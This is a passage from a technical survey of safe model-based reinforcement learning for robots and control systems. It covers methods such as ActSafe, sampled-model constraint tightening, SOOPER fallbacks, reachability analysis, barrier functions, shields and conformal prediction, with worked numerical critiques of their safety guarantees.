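A different learning rule would not avoid this problem. Suppose a robot on a dark ledge has to step left or right, and the drop is on the left under one model and on the right under the other. If it steps left with probability q, it falls with probability q under the first model and 1 − q under the second. One of these probabilities is at least 50 per cent, and the robot has no data before its first step to help it choose.

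Papers on safe exploration therefore assume a safe starting policy. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy whose expected cost is no more than d − Δ under every model the prior allows, for some margin Δ > 0. Such a policy might come from a simulator, recorded data or human demonstrations. It can be slow or clumsy, because learning will improve on it.

### ActSafe and the growing safe set

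The best policy may fail the test at first because the agent knows too little about it. An agent that only looks for reward among the permitted policies may never collect the data needed for a better one to pass. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by splitting learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores reward and runs the permitted policy expected to encounter the most epistemic uncertainty. In the second, it maximises reward among the policies permitted by then.

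In the theoretical version, the safe set starts with the assumed safe policies and grows outwards. A new policy π joins if it is close enough to a policy π′ already in the set:

(worst-case cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D is a bound on how much more π could cost than π′, given how much their actions differ. The bound is very conservative. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise is 0.1, and the cost and the next state change by at most one unit per unit of action. If the two policies' actions differ by e at every step, D is about 100,000e. If a policy's worst-case cost is 10 below the budget, D then guarantees safety only for policies whose actions differ from that policy's by at most about 0.0001.

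The theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. And after finitely many episodes n, the agent's policy earns within ε of the best reward available in the part of policy space that it could safely reach. A sufficient n satisfies

n/(γβ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1) T⁶/ε²,

where H is the number of times the safe set has to expand. The constant depends on the noise, the number of state coordinates, and the largest reward and cost. For the 100-step task above, with four state coordinates, rewards of at most 1 per step, one expansion and ε = 1, this asks for more than 10¹⁴ episodes. So the theorem proves that learning ends, but says almost nothing about when.

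In experiments by As and colleagues, a simplified version of ActSafe that used Gaussian processes learned two standard simulated tasks in ten episodes, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. It incurred no safety costs while it learned. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did incur safety costs, as did an exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe earned less reward than either because it was more cautious.

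For tasks with camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process. A network with random initial weights gives no information about which actions are safe, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement. After that, it still broke the limits, but much less than the other methods did. Those first steps were under 5 per cent of the data, but on a real robot someone would have to supervise them.

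### Replacing the worst case with sampled models

Vignola and colleagues replace the maximum over F_n with a finite number of sampled models. Their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, draws M whole functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. A policy may run only if it meets a slightly reduced budget under every sampled function.

This works if at least one sample is close to the truth. Call a sample close if each of its coordinates is within ζ of f* at every input. The number of samples needed comes from a lemma by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Its proof has three steps:

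1. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere with some small probability, written e^(−φ). The number φ is the small-ball exponent, and it grows as ζ shrinks.
2. The true gap g is not zero, but its norm is at most B. Moving the target from zero to g multiplies the probability by at least e^(−B²/2).
3. All d_x coordinates must be close at once, so one sample succeeds with probability at least p = exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ)). All M samples fail with probability at most (1 − p)^M.

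Setting that last figure to at most δ gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

Scenario optimisation also tests a decision on sampled models, but it assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples. Here the Gaussian process only provides a dense enough sample of functions. The lemma requires the complexity limit B but no assumption about how plausible each function is.

As data arrive, the method clips every sample to the current error bounds. If a sample predicts 14 cm and the bounds are 8 cm and 12 cm, the prediction becomes 12 cm. As long as the true value lies between the bounds, clipping never moves a sample farther from it. Clipping also removes extreme predictions that are inconsistent with the data, so more policies pass.

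Even a close sample is not exact, so the method lowers the budget inside the model by an amount Δ_ζ. This is called constraint tightening. To find the amount, compare an episode under f* with one under the close sample. At each step, the predicted next states differ by at most ζ√d_x. Random noise blurs this difference, and the more noise there is, the less the two distributions of next states can be told apart. The difference can therefore change the expected future cost by at most ζ√d_x/σ_w times the largest possible total, T·C_max, where C_max is the largest cost of one step. Adding this up over T steps gives

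Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w.

The safety theorem follows in one line. If a policy meets the tightened budget under all the samples, it meets it under the close one, f̃, even though nobody knows which one that is:

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, f̃) + Δ_ζ ≤ (d − Δ_ζ) + Δ_ζ = d.

This holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because there may be no close sample or the error bounds may fail, each with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, that probability is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee covers the expected cost of each policy the agent runs, so a single episode can still go over the budget.

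The agent also always has at least one permitted policy. The clipped samples stay within the limits of the prior model, where the assumed safe starting policy meets the budget with a margin of Δ. The theorem requires Δ_ζ to be smaller than Δ, so this policy is always permitted.

### What the proof costs

For a task with four state dimensions, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, the tightening is

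ζ × 2 × 10,000 × 1 / 0.1 = 200,000ζ.

The total cost of an episode can't exceed 100. To limit the tightening to 10, the designer needs ζ = 0.00005, one two-thousandth of the noise. A less noisy robot needs an even smaller ζ, because the derivation relies on noise to hide the model's errors. Vignola and colleagues note that other assumptions could replace Gaussian noise, but the data needed would then grow exponentially with episode length.

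The lemma also requires many samples. With B = 1 and a small-ball exponent of 2, one sample is close with probability e^(−4 × 2.5) = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. For δ = 0.05, the lemma then requires about 66,000 samples, or about 197 million if the exponent is 4.

An exponent of 2 is also far too low for the ζ that this task needs. Suppose the prior variance is 1. At any single input, a random function is within 0.17 of zero with probability e^(−2), and it is less likely to stay that close everywhere. An exponent of 2 therefore requires ζ to be at least 0.17, which would make the tightening at least 34,000 on a task whose cost never exceeds 100. With ζ = 0.00005, the exponent is at least 10.1, and the lemma requires more than 8 × 10¹⁸ samples.

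How fast the exponent grows depends on the kernel. Prajapat and colleagues give upper limits for two common families. For the very smooth squared-exponential kernel, the limit is a power of log(1/ζ). For the rougher Matérn kernels, it is a power of 1/ζ, and the sample count is exponential in that quantity. Prajapat and colleagues used up to 20 million samples in a simulated car example. Vignola and colleagues call the lemma a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples work in practice.

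### Exploring only when the agent would learn too little

With an exploration bonus of the kind described earlier, the designer has to choose the size of the bonus. If it is too large, the agent wastes time on irrelevant places, and if it is too small, the agent settles too early. Vignola and colleagues use a constraint instead. In each episode, the agent looks for the policy that will

maximise J_r(π, m_n) subject to J_c(π, f̃ᵢ) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every sample i, and U_n(π) ≥ u_n.

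J_r is the expected total reward under the mean prediction. U_n is the expected sum of the epistemic uncertainty σ_n along the episode, and u_n is the threshold for U_n. If the agent would already learn enough from the policy with the highest reward, the last constraint has no effect. If no safe policy can reach the threshold, every safe policy is well understood and learning stops.

The second theorem shows that this must happen eventually. In each episode before the end, the agent encounters at least u_n of predicted uncertainty, but for suitable kernels, the total it can encounter grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Learning therefore ends after a number of episodes proportional to γ³/ε², with a constant that again contains the sixth power of the episode length. At that point, the predicted reward of every permitted policy is within ε/2 of its real reward, so the policy with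 the highest predicted reward has a real reward within ε of that of the best policy covered by the theorem.

The theorem covers only those safe policies that the agent can reach from a safe starting policy by a continuous change, with every policy on the way safe by a margin slightly larger than ε + Δ_ζ. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Any gradual change from one route to the other goes through a policy that hits the obstacle. If the starting policy goes left, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the right-hand route, even if it is much faster.

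The theorem's threshold is also very low. With ε = 1, β = 4 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the threshold u_n is 0.000125 for a whole episode of the 100-step task, so the agent would explore for a very long time. Vignola and colleagues instead tuned the threshold and kept it fixed. On the pendulum, their agent reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

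### A cost penalty and a fallback policy

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also avoids the worst-case search, but does so by keeping the safe starting policy available as a fallback throughout learning. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the fallback. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

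For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 3. If the action followed by the fallback is estimated to add at most 5, the total is at most 8 and the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 8 instead, the total could reach 11, so the fallback takes over. The agent can therefore visit places that the fallback alone would avoid, as long as the fallback can still get it out within the budget.

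The pessimistic estimate comes from simulating the mean prediction with a higher cost at each step:

penalised cost = c(s, a) + λ‖σ_n(s, a)‖, with λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d_x) β/σ_w.

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost and the kernel's maximum value. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total penalised cost is at least the worst-case cost over all models within the error bounds. The argument resembles the one for constraint tightening. A model error can affect all future costs, and noise limits the size of this effect. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode.

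This penalty weight, λ, follows from the assumptions, unlike the one in SPiDR, and it is very large. With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, four state dimensions, β = 4 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 12,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 12 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

The penalty depends on the uncertainty along the fallback's path, so it shrinks as data accumulate there. This is an advantage over the fixed tightening Δ_ζ, which depends only on ζ and stays the same however much the agent learns. However, the penalty is still based on the worst error at every step, whereas each sampled model is one consistent function for the whole episode.

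SOOPER also has a stronger guarantee about reward. ActSafe may perform arbitrarily badly during its exploration stage, but Wendl and colleagues bound SOOPER's total regret over all N episodes. The bound grows roughly as √N for kernels whose information gain grows slowly. To achieve this, the agent practises in simulated episodes that end whenever the fallback would take over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more by itself.

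In practice, Wendl and colleagues use an ensemble and treat λ as a tunable setting. On the cart-pole task, increasing λ kept the cost within the budget more reliably but reduced the reward. SOOPER also stayed within the budget on five simulated tasks in which the starting policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. On a real race car, over five random seeds, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout.

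### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The experiments by Vignola and colleagues depart from their own theorems in several ways, even where they use Gaussian processes.

| | Theorems | Gaussian-process experiments | Ensemble experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | At least the lemma's count | 30 | 5 |
| Source of the models | Whole functions, drawn once and clipped | A new draw at every step | Separately trained networks |
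| Basis for the safety claim | Proof, with probability 1 − 2δ | Measured costs | Measured costs |

The Gaussian-process version met the cost limit in every episode on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five seeds each, and came close to the best reward. When the limit was enforced only under the mean prediction, the agent broke it on both tasks. The two versions differ only in that respect, so this is good evidence that planning for several models matters.

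The main runs drew a new model at every step, as TS1 does, and the theory does not cover this practice. Redrawing can badly understate the risk, as it did in the ledge example, but it caused no visible harm here. In a separate comparison, neither the redrawn models nor the whole functions that the theory prescribes led to violations. A third version, which drew new functions from the updated posterior in each episode, had small violations on the cart-pole task. But each of these checks used only five test runs per episode, too few to detect a rare failure.

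Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble for the race car because Gaussian processes become too slow with the model's 45 inputs. These inputs are a short history rather than just the current state, because the car runs at 60 control steps per second with delays in both steering and measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, and the safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions to a level that allowed light contact. Training began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy and continued for 75 episodes on the real car.

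Over three seeds, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during learning. Three seeds is a small sample, and an average over them can hide one bad run.

Vignola and colleagues describe the ensemble version as a heuristic not covered by the theorems. No lemma guarantees that one of five trained networks is close to the true dynamics. The confidence-set argument also needs an error bound that holds at every input, which the spread between networks does not provide. In simulation, the ensemble nevertheless stayed within its limits on five tasks, each run 25 times. On the cart-pole task, five networks were enough, and adding more widened the margin to the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

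## How is an uncertain model used to keep a system out of forbidden states?

A limit on expected cost lets an agent enter a forbidden state if it does so rarely enough. The owner of a drone that flies over a crowd wants a limit on the probability of it ever crashing, because safe flights do not make up for a crash.

This probability grows with every step. If the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden state at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the designer has to limit the risk at each step to about 0.005 per cent. If failures at different steps share a cause, the total can be lower, as it was for 100 crossings of one ledge. A designer who doesn't know how the steps are related can use the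 union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities.

A designer cannot always guarantee that a system will never enter a forbidden state. If wind is modeled as Gaussian noise, a gust of any strength has a positive probability. When a drone with limited motor power has to stay inside a bounded region, its risk of leaving at each step never falls below some positive minimum, so in an endless flight it will eventually leave. For this reason, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* defines safety over a finite number of steps. Other methods assume that disturbances have a known limit.

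Avoiding forbidden states also requires looking ahead. A robot that is 10 cm from an edge and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not fallen yet, but it can't stop in time. The agent therefore has to avoid every state from which failure is unavoidable, and which states those are depends on the uncertain dynamics.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the states from which a controller can keep the system safe whatever a bounded disturbance does. Suppose the robot's brakes can slow it by 4 m/s², and an unknown slope may push it towards the edge with an acceleration of up to D. From speed v, it needs a distance of

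v² / (2(4 − D))

to stop. At 2 m/s this is 0.5 m if D is 0, 1 m if D is 2 and 2 m if D is 3. If D is 4 or more, the robot may be unable to stop at all. The safe set consists of all combinations of speed and distance that leave enough room, so a larger D makes it smaller.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) learn this limit from data in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their model has a known part and an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance and gives a range for it at each state. The analysis treats control as a game against an opponent who can choose any disturbance within that range, much as in a robust decision process. The learning algorithm can take any action inside the safe set, but the safe controller takes over at the boundary.

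The guarantee holds only if the range contains the real disturbance, at least in the states that matter for safety. A wide range restricts learning, while a narrow one may not hold. Fisac and colleagues therefore also check the range against new observations during operation. If the disturbance is strictly inside the range, and neither can change abruptly from place to place, the range remains valid for at least

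(distance from the disturbance to the edge of the range) / ((L₁ + L₂) × top speed)

seconds. L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the disturbance and the range can change with the state. For example, if the disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the range, both can change by 1 m/s² per metre, and the robot moves at no more than 2 m/s, the range is good for another 0.125 seconds. When confidence in the range falls, the safe controller steps in early.

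The researchers tested this on a small drone, which learned to fly up and down near the ground without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. When they switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered, the drone backed away from the disturbed air. Without the check, the drone could hit the ground even while the safe controller was flying it.

The main obstacle is computation, because a standard solver stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a system with four variables needs 10⁸ points, and a drone with 12 needs 10²⁴. Fisac and colleagues point to ways of splitting some large systems into smaller ones, but their own examples have few variables.

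### Barrier functions

A barrier function checks one action at a time, which takes much less computation. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in forbidden ones, and requires every action to satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there, because each step can use up at most a fraction κ of what is left. Suppose h is the distance to the edge and κ is 0.2. A robot 50 cm from the edge may move at most 10 cm closer in one step, then at most 8 cm, and so on.

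With a learned model, the agent only has a prediction of h(s′). If that prediction may be wrong by up to m, the designer adds m to the right-hand side:

predicted h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s) + m.

With m = 3 cm, the robot may plan to move only 7 cm closer from 50 cm away, and at 15 cm it may not plan to move closer at all. Under these limits, the real distance still satisfies the original condition. Allowing for model error therefore creates a strip along the edge, m/κ wide, where the robot may not plan to move closer.

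The proof also requires that a permitted action always exists. Distance alone is a poor choice of h for a fast robot with weak brakes, because the robot may reach a state where no action satisfies the condition. A good h takes speed into account, and finding one for a complicated system can be as hard as reachability analysis.

Many barrier methods use a control-affine model, which predicts the next state as f(s) + g(s)a. Because the action a enters the prediction linearly, a fast standard solver can find the permitted action closest to the policy's proposed action for suitable barrier functions h.

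*CAPSULE* learns such a model with an ensemble, using a million recorded transitions, before the agent starts to act. Its margin comes from the predicted noise, and the condition becomes

h( s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)a − p σ̄(s) ) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s) − ε.

Here f̄, ḡ and σ̄ are averages over the ensemble, and p sets the confidence level. The slack ε, which is heavily penalized, lets the solver return an action even when none satisfies the condition. This keeps the robot running but loses the guarantee, and the paper has no theorem that bounds how often violations happen.

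The margin is also weaker than it looks, because it does not widen when the networks' mean predictions disagree. The paper presents the ensemble as capturing total uncertainty, but σ̄ is only the average noise that the networks predict. In the earlier example, five networks predicted distances between 10 and 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The total standard deviation is 1.34 cm, but the margin uses 1 cm, and it would still use 1 cm if the means differed by a metre.

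Another problem is the sign of the margin, because the printed formula lowers every predicted coordinate. That is cautious for a minimum height, but lowering a predicted speed makes a speed limit look easier to meet. All the experiments used speed limits, so the protection there depends on how the code handles the sign. These experiments are the only evidence of safety for *CAPSULE*. On three simulated robots with five seeds each, it had fewer violations than three methods that limit expected cost, although one of those methods earned more reward on two of the robots.

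*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to learn a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions at each state, so h does not have to be designed. A filter moves any proposed action to the nearest point on the permitted side. The network trains only in the learned model, where it receives a reward for each step that is safe and within the region of low epistemic uncertainty, and a large penalty for leaving the safe states or that region. As the agent collects data, the low-uncertainty region grows and the filter permits more actions.

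On a cart-pole task, the method had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, it had at most one-hundredth as many failures as the methods it was compared with. These counts exclude failures during the collection of the initial data. If accurate, the network's value estimate gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure, but only within the model. For the real system, the results are again evidence of fewer violations but not a proof of safety.

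### Shields

A shield lets the learned policy act as long as a trusted backup policy can still return the system to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The agent may leave this region if it can still get back.

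Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. It uses PILCO's moment matching to calculate a Gaussian distribution over states at each predicted step. It draws a region around each mean, wide enough for the chosen risk level. If every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

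The size of these regions depends on the model's uncertainty, so the backup controller takes over sooner in unfamiliar places. SOOPER's fallback, described earlier, works similarly but compares an expected cost with a budget, whereas this shield limits the probability of entering a forbidden state.

The safety theorem uses a union bound, so if the risk at step t is at most εₜ, the probability of any failure is at most the sum of the εₜ. A risk of 0.01 per cent per step therefore guarantees at least a 98 per cent probability of safety over 200 steps and 90 per cent over 1,000. These figures match the guarantees that Goodall lists, although the caption gives a per-step risk ten times smaller. For an endless run, the designer can shrink the tolerances εₜ fast enough to keep their sum finite, but the shield must then keep getting stricter.

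An alternative is to sample many possible futures and check that all of them are safe. To confirm a risk of 0.01 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, this takes about 46,000 samples for every action. The Gaussian calculation avoids that cost, but it relies on stronger assumptions:

- The backup controller keeps the system in the invariant set despite all disturbances and measurement noise.
- Disturbances have a known limit, and the dynamics do not change abruptly between nearby states.
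- The Gaussian process is calibrated over the whole predicted recovery.
- The distribution over states stays close to Gaussian.

Calibration is the hardest of these to establish, because moment matching can badly underestimate the effect of a steady drift, as it did on the ledge. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case.

Goodall tested whether the distribution at each predicted step was Gaussian, using 5,000 simulated samples per step. On one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 steps failed the test. Even a pass would not confirm that the Gaussian fits the rare events the shield has to prevent, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples.

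The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a whole recovery fails with probability at most εₜ, while the regions limit the risk at each predicted step separately. By the union bound, a 100-step recovery with a 0.01 per cent risk at each step could fail with a probability of up to 1 per cent. The real risk may be much lower, but the stated guarantee needs a stricter check than the one in the algorithm.

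In the experiments, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training on any of ten tasks, with five seeds each. It had violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated. The table compares it with two standard methods that limit expected cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on four of the tasks. Each entry gives the average reward and, in brackets, the measured probability of staying safe.

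| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Balance it while moving at a set speed | 31 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive around a badly placed obstacle | 23 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The comparison is uneven because the other two methods had no backup controller. The hopping result is also weak evidence about learning, since the shield intervened at every step and the robot stood still under the backup controller, collecting the reward for not falling. Goodall concludes that performance depends heavily on the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. Finding a large enough set for complex robots with contact forces remains an open problem.

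### Interval decision processes

The shield needs a Gaussian distribution because it works with continuous states. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by dividing the state space into a finite number of regions. It assumes that the system's response to its controls is linear and known, but that the distribution of the noise is unknown. The noise may come from turbulence, for example, which a Gaussian distribution often describes badly.

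The method uses noise samples from a simulator, past records or experiments to estimate where an action leads. It finds how often the next state lands in each region and turns each frequency into a range that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which every transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. These ranges capture both the randomness of the transitions and the uncertainty about their true probabilities.

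Suppose 980 of 1,000 noise samples take a drone to a safe region. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, puts the true probability within 5.1 percentage points of 98 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. Over ten such steps, the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, but the guaranteed lower bound is only 48 per cent. With 100,000 samples, that bound rises to 78 per cent. Badings and colleagues use sharper bounds from scenario optimisation, but small uncertainties still compound over successive steps.

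A planner then looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a target safely when every transition probability takes its worst value within its range. Dynamic programming can find this policy because the ranges are rectangular. At the chosen confidence level, the real system's probability of success is at least as high as the calculated one. If the calculated probability is too low, the designer collects more noise samples and repeats the calculation.

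The confidence level applies to the whole table of ranges at once, so a longer task does not lower it. Badings and colleagues can therefore give guarantees for tasks with no time limit, such as eventually reaching a landing site without entering a forbidden area. Even for 10,000 ranges to be correct together, the union bound widens each one in the example only from 5.1 to 8.5 percentage points.

Here the guarantee is proved without assuming any particular shape for the noise distribution. But that distribution must stay the same over time, and the ranges do not account for errors in the linear dynamics, which are assumed to be known. The number of regions also limits the method, though it has handled models with hundreds of millions of transitions, partly by merging states with similar probabilities of success and giving each merged state the lowest of those probabilities.

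### Conformal prediction

Reachability analysis, barrier functions and shields all need a bound on the model's error. Conformal prediction calculates this bound from past errors and works with any model, including a neural network whose own uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

The designer runs the system n times, compares each outcome with the model's prediction, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the next error with probability at least 1 − α, the designer uses the error in position

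k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the limit is the 95th smallest error. The argument is short. If the new error is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. The chance that it is among the lowest 95 is therefore 95 per cent.

This 95 per cent is an average over possible sets of past errors and over situations. For one particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points. Coverage can also vary between situations. If 90 per cent of starting states are easy and 10 per cent are hard, the limit could hold every time from the easy ones and only half the time from the hard ones.

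Covering a whole trajectory takes more data. To cover 50 steps with a total risk of 5 per cent, the union bound allows a risk of 0.1 per cent at each step. The formula then needs at least 999 calibration runs, and with exactly 999, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded there. A method by Cleaveland and colleagues needs fewer runs. It gives each run a single score, the largest of its 50 errors after weighting, and applies the formula to these scores, so 99 runs are again enough. The weights keep the late steps, where errors are usually largest, from determining the limits for all the others, but the designer has to choose the weights using separate data.

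### From error limits to a safety certificate

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines these limits with a simple form of reachability analysis. A neural network predicts one trajectory from each starting state, and the conformal limit defines a region around each predicted state. A starting state passes the check if none of these regions touches a forbidden state. The limits account for both chance and model error, because both contribute to the recorded errors.

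The certificate then combines three sources of doubt. If a share v of N test starts pass, the probability of staying safe is at least

( v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The square root accounts for the limited number of test starts, α is the chance that a trajectory leaves its regions, and δ is the chance that the test starts are misleading. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 test starts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the method certifies only 83 per cent safety even if every start passes. A higher figure would require a smaller α, which would widen the regions so that fewer starts pass.

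The theorem assumes that the conformal limits hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The trajectories that leave their regions could all begin from states that passed. The designer can allow for this by subtracting α from the share that passes instead of multiplying the share by 1 − α. With the settings above, the published formula already gives a lower figure than this correction whenever the share, after the allowance for limited testing, is above about 69 per cent. High certificates therefore remain valid, setting aside the small variation between calibration sets.

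On a cart-pole task, Ma and colleagues could certify their policy for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of five rival methods had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps. On simulated drones, two rivals matched the method's long certificates, but only because their drones stayed almost still, and they earned very little reward. The method also had few violations in much longer runs, though the evidence there is only empirical. The union bound and the trajectory score gave nearly the same certificates because the trained systems had similar errors at every step.

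### When the policy changes

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the past errors and the new one would be equally likely in any order. A learning agent easily breaks this condition. Suppose the designer records the model's errors while a robot walks slowly, and the policy then learns to run. The robot visits states where the model has little data, and the model's errors there may be much larger than any recorded before. Adding a safety filter after calibration can also break exchangeability, because the filter changes the robot's actions.

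Ma and colleagues can avoid the problem by calibrating with the finished policy, so their certificate does not cover training, which starts with random actions.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the limit during operation instead. The program keeps a working miss rate αₖ, which it uses in the formula for the limit, and updates it after every step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ).

Here α is the target miss rate, η sets the speed of adjustment, and eₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit (a miss) and 0 if not. A miss lowers αₖ, which widens the next limit, and a run of successes gradually narrows it.

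Adding up these updates over K steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αₖ₊₁)/(ηK), with k = K in the last term.

The second part shrinks as K grows, so the average miss rate approaches the target even if the policy or the environment changes. With a target of 2 per cent, η = 0.05 and αₖ starting at the target, there can be at most 21 misses in 1,000 steps. But the rule does not control when they happen, so all 21 could come when the robot is next to the edge. The result also requires the limit to become infinite if αₖ falls to zero or below, and a barrier condition with an infinite margin permits no action.

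*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this adaptive limit as the margin in a barrier condition. The method starts with a rough physical model and learns a control-affine correction to it. The recorded error is the difference between the predicted and real values of the barrier condition, so a mistake that does not affect safety does not widen the margin. The control-affine form also makes it faster to find a permitted action, which took 0.38 milliseconds on a cart-pole, compared with 2.51 milliseconds for a model without that form.

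They ran each version 100 times on two simulated systems. The rough model had the wrong masses for both, and the drone also faced a wind that the model left out. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe throughout learning.

| Version | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier with the adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

This is strong evidence that the margin matters, though the violations without it were small. On the cart-pole, h has a maximum of 1, and its lowest value per run averaged −0.013 without the margin.

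The theorem does not explain these success rates. It assumes that the margin is large enough with probability 1 − α at every step, whereas the adaptive rule controls only the long-run average miss rate. Even the assumed guarantee would be weak over a whole run. With a miss rate of 2 per cent and independent steps, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps is 64 per cent. The runs did better because a miss causes a violation only if the system is already close to the boundary. The adaptive margin widens only after a miss, so a sudden gust near the boundary could cause a violation before the margin widens.

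## What does each guarantee promise, and when is it void?

A 95 per cent safety guarantee can mean that a policy is safe under 95 per cent of the candidate models, or that 95 per cent of possible datasets lead to a correct error bound. The table shows what each kind of guarantee covers and what must be true for it to hold.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over models | The expected cost, averaged over μ, is within the budget. There is no percentage. | μ gives dangerous models enough weight |
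| Share of posterior models | The policy meets its target under models that hold at least 95% of the plausibility. | The prior and the noise model are sound |
| Confidence set built from random data | Whichever allowed model is true, at least 95% of the datasets it could produce lead to a set that contains it. | The complexity limit and the noise level are correct |
| Worst reweighting of μ | The expected cost is within the budget under every permitted reweighting. There is no percentage. | A permitted reweighting describes the real environment |
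| Coverage over calibration data | The new error is within the limit in 95% of cases, counting over both the calibration data and the new run. | The new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs |

Domain randomisation aims for good average performance across the randomised models. Behzadian and colleagues optimise for a share of the posterior models, and Vignola and colleagues build a confidence set. Queeney and Benosman protect against the worst-case reweighting, and conformal prediction provides coverage over calibration data.

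### Bayesian and frequentist confidence

Suppose that 90 per cent of ledges are good, and that a robot approves a ledge after ten crossings without a fall. Bayes' rule gives a 96 per cent probability that an approved ledge is good. If robots use this approval rule on many ledges, 96 per cent of the ledges they approve will be good.

However, a robot crosses a bad ledge ten times without a fall 39 per cent of the time, so the same rule approves 39 per cent of bad ledges. A frequentist guarantee limits the error separately for each possible truth. To approve at most 5 per cent of bad ledges, the robot needs 32 crossings without a fall.

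This stricter limit holds no matter what share of ledges is good, but it doesn't give the chance that an approved ledge is good. If only one ledge in 1,000 were good, about 98 per cent of the ledges approved after 32 safe crossings would be bad.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, draw the same distinction for learned dynamics. Robust controllers need frequentist bounds because they must work for the one system that exists. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also recommends non-Bayesian bounds where a robust safety guarantee is required.

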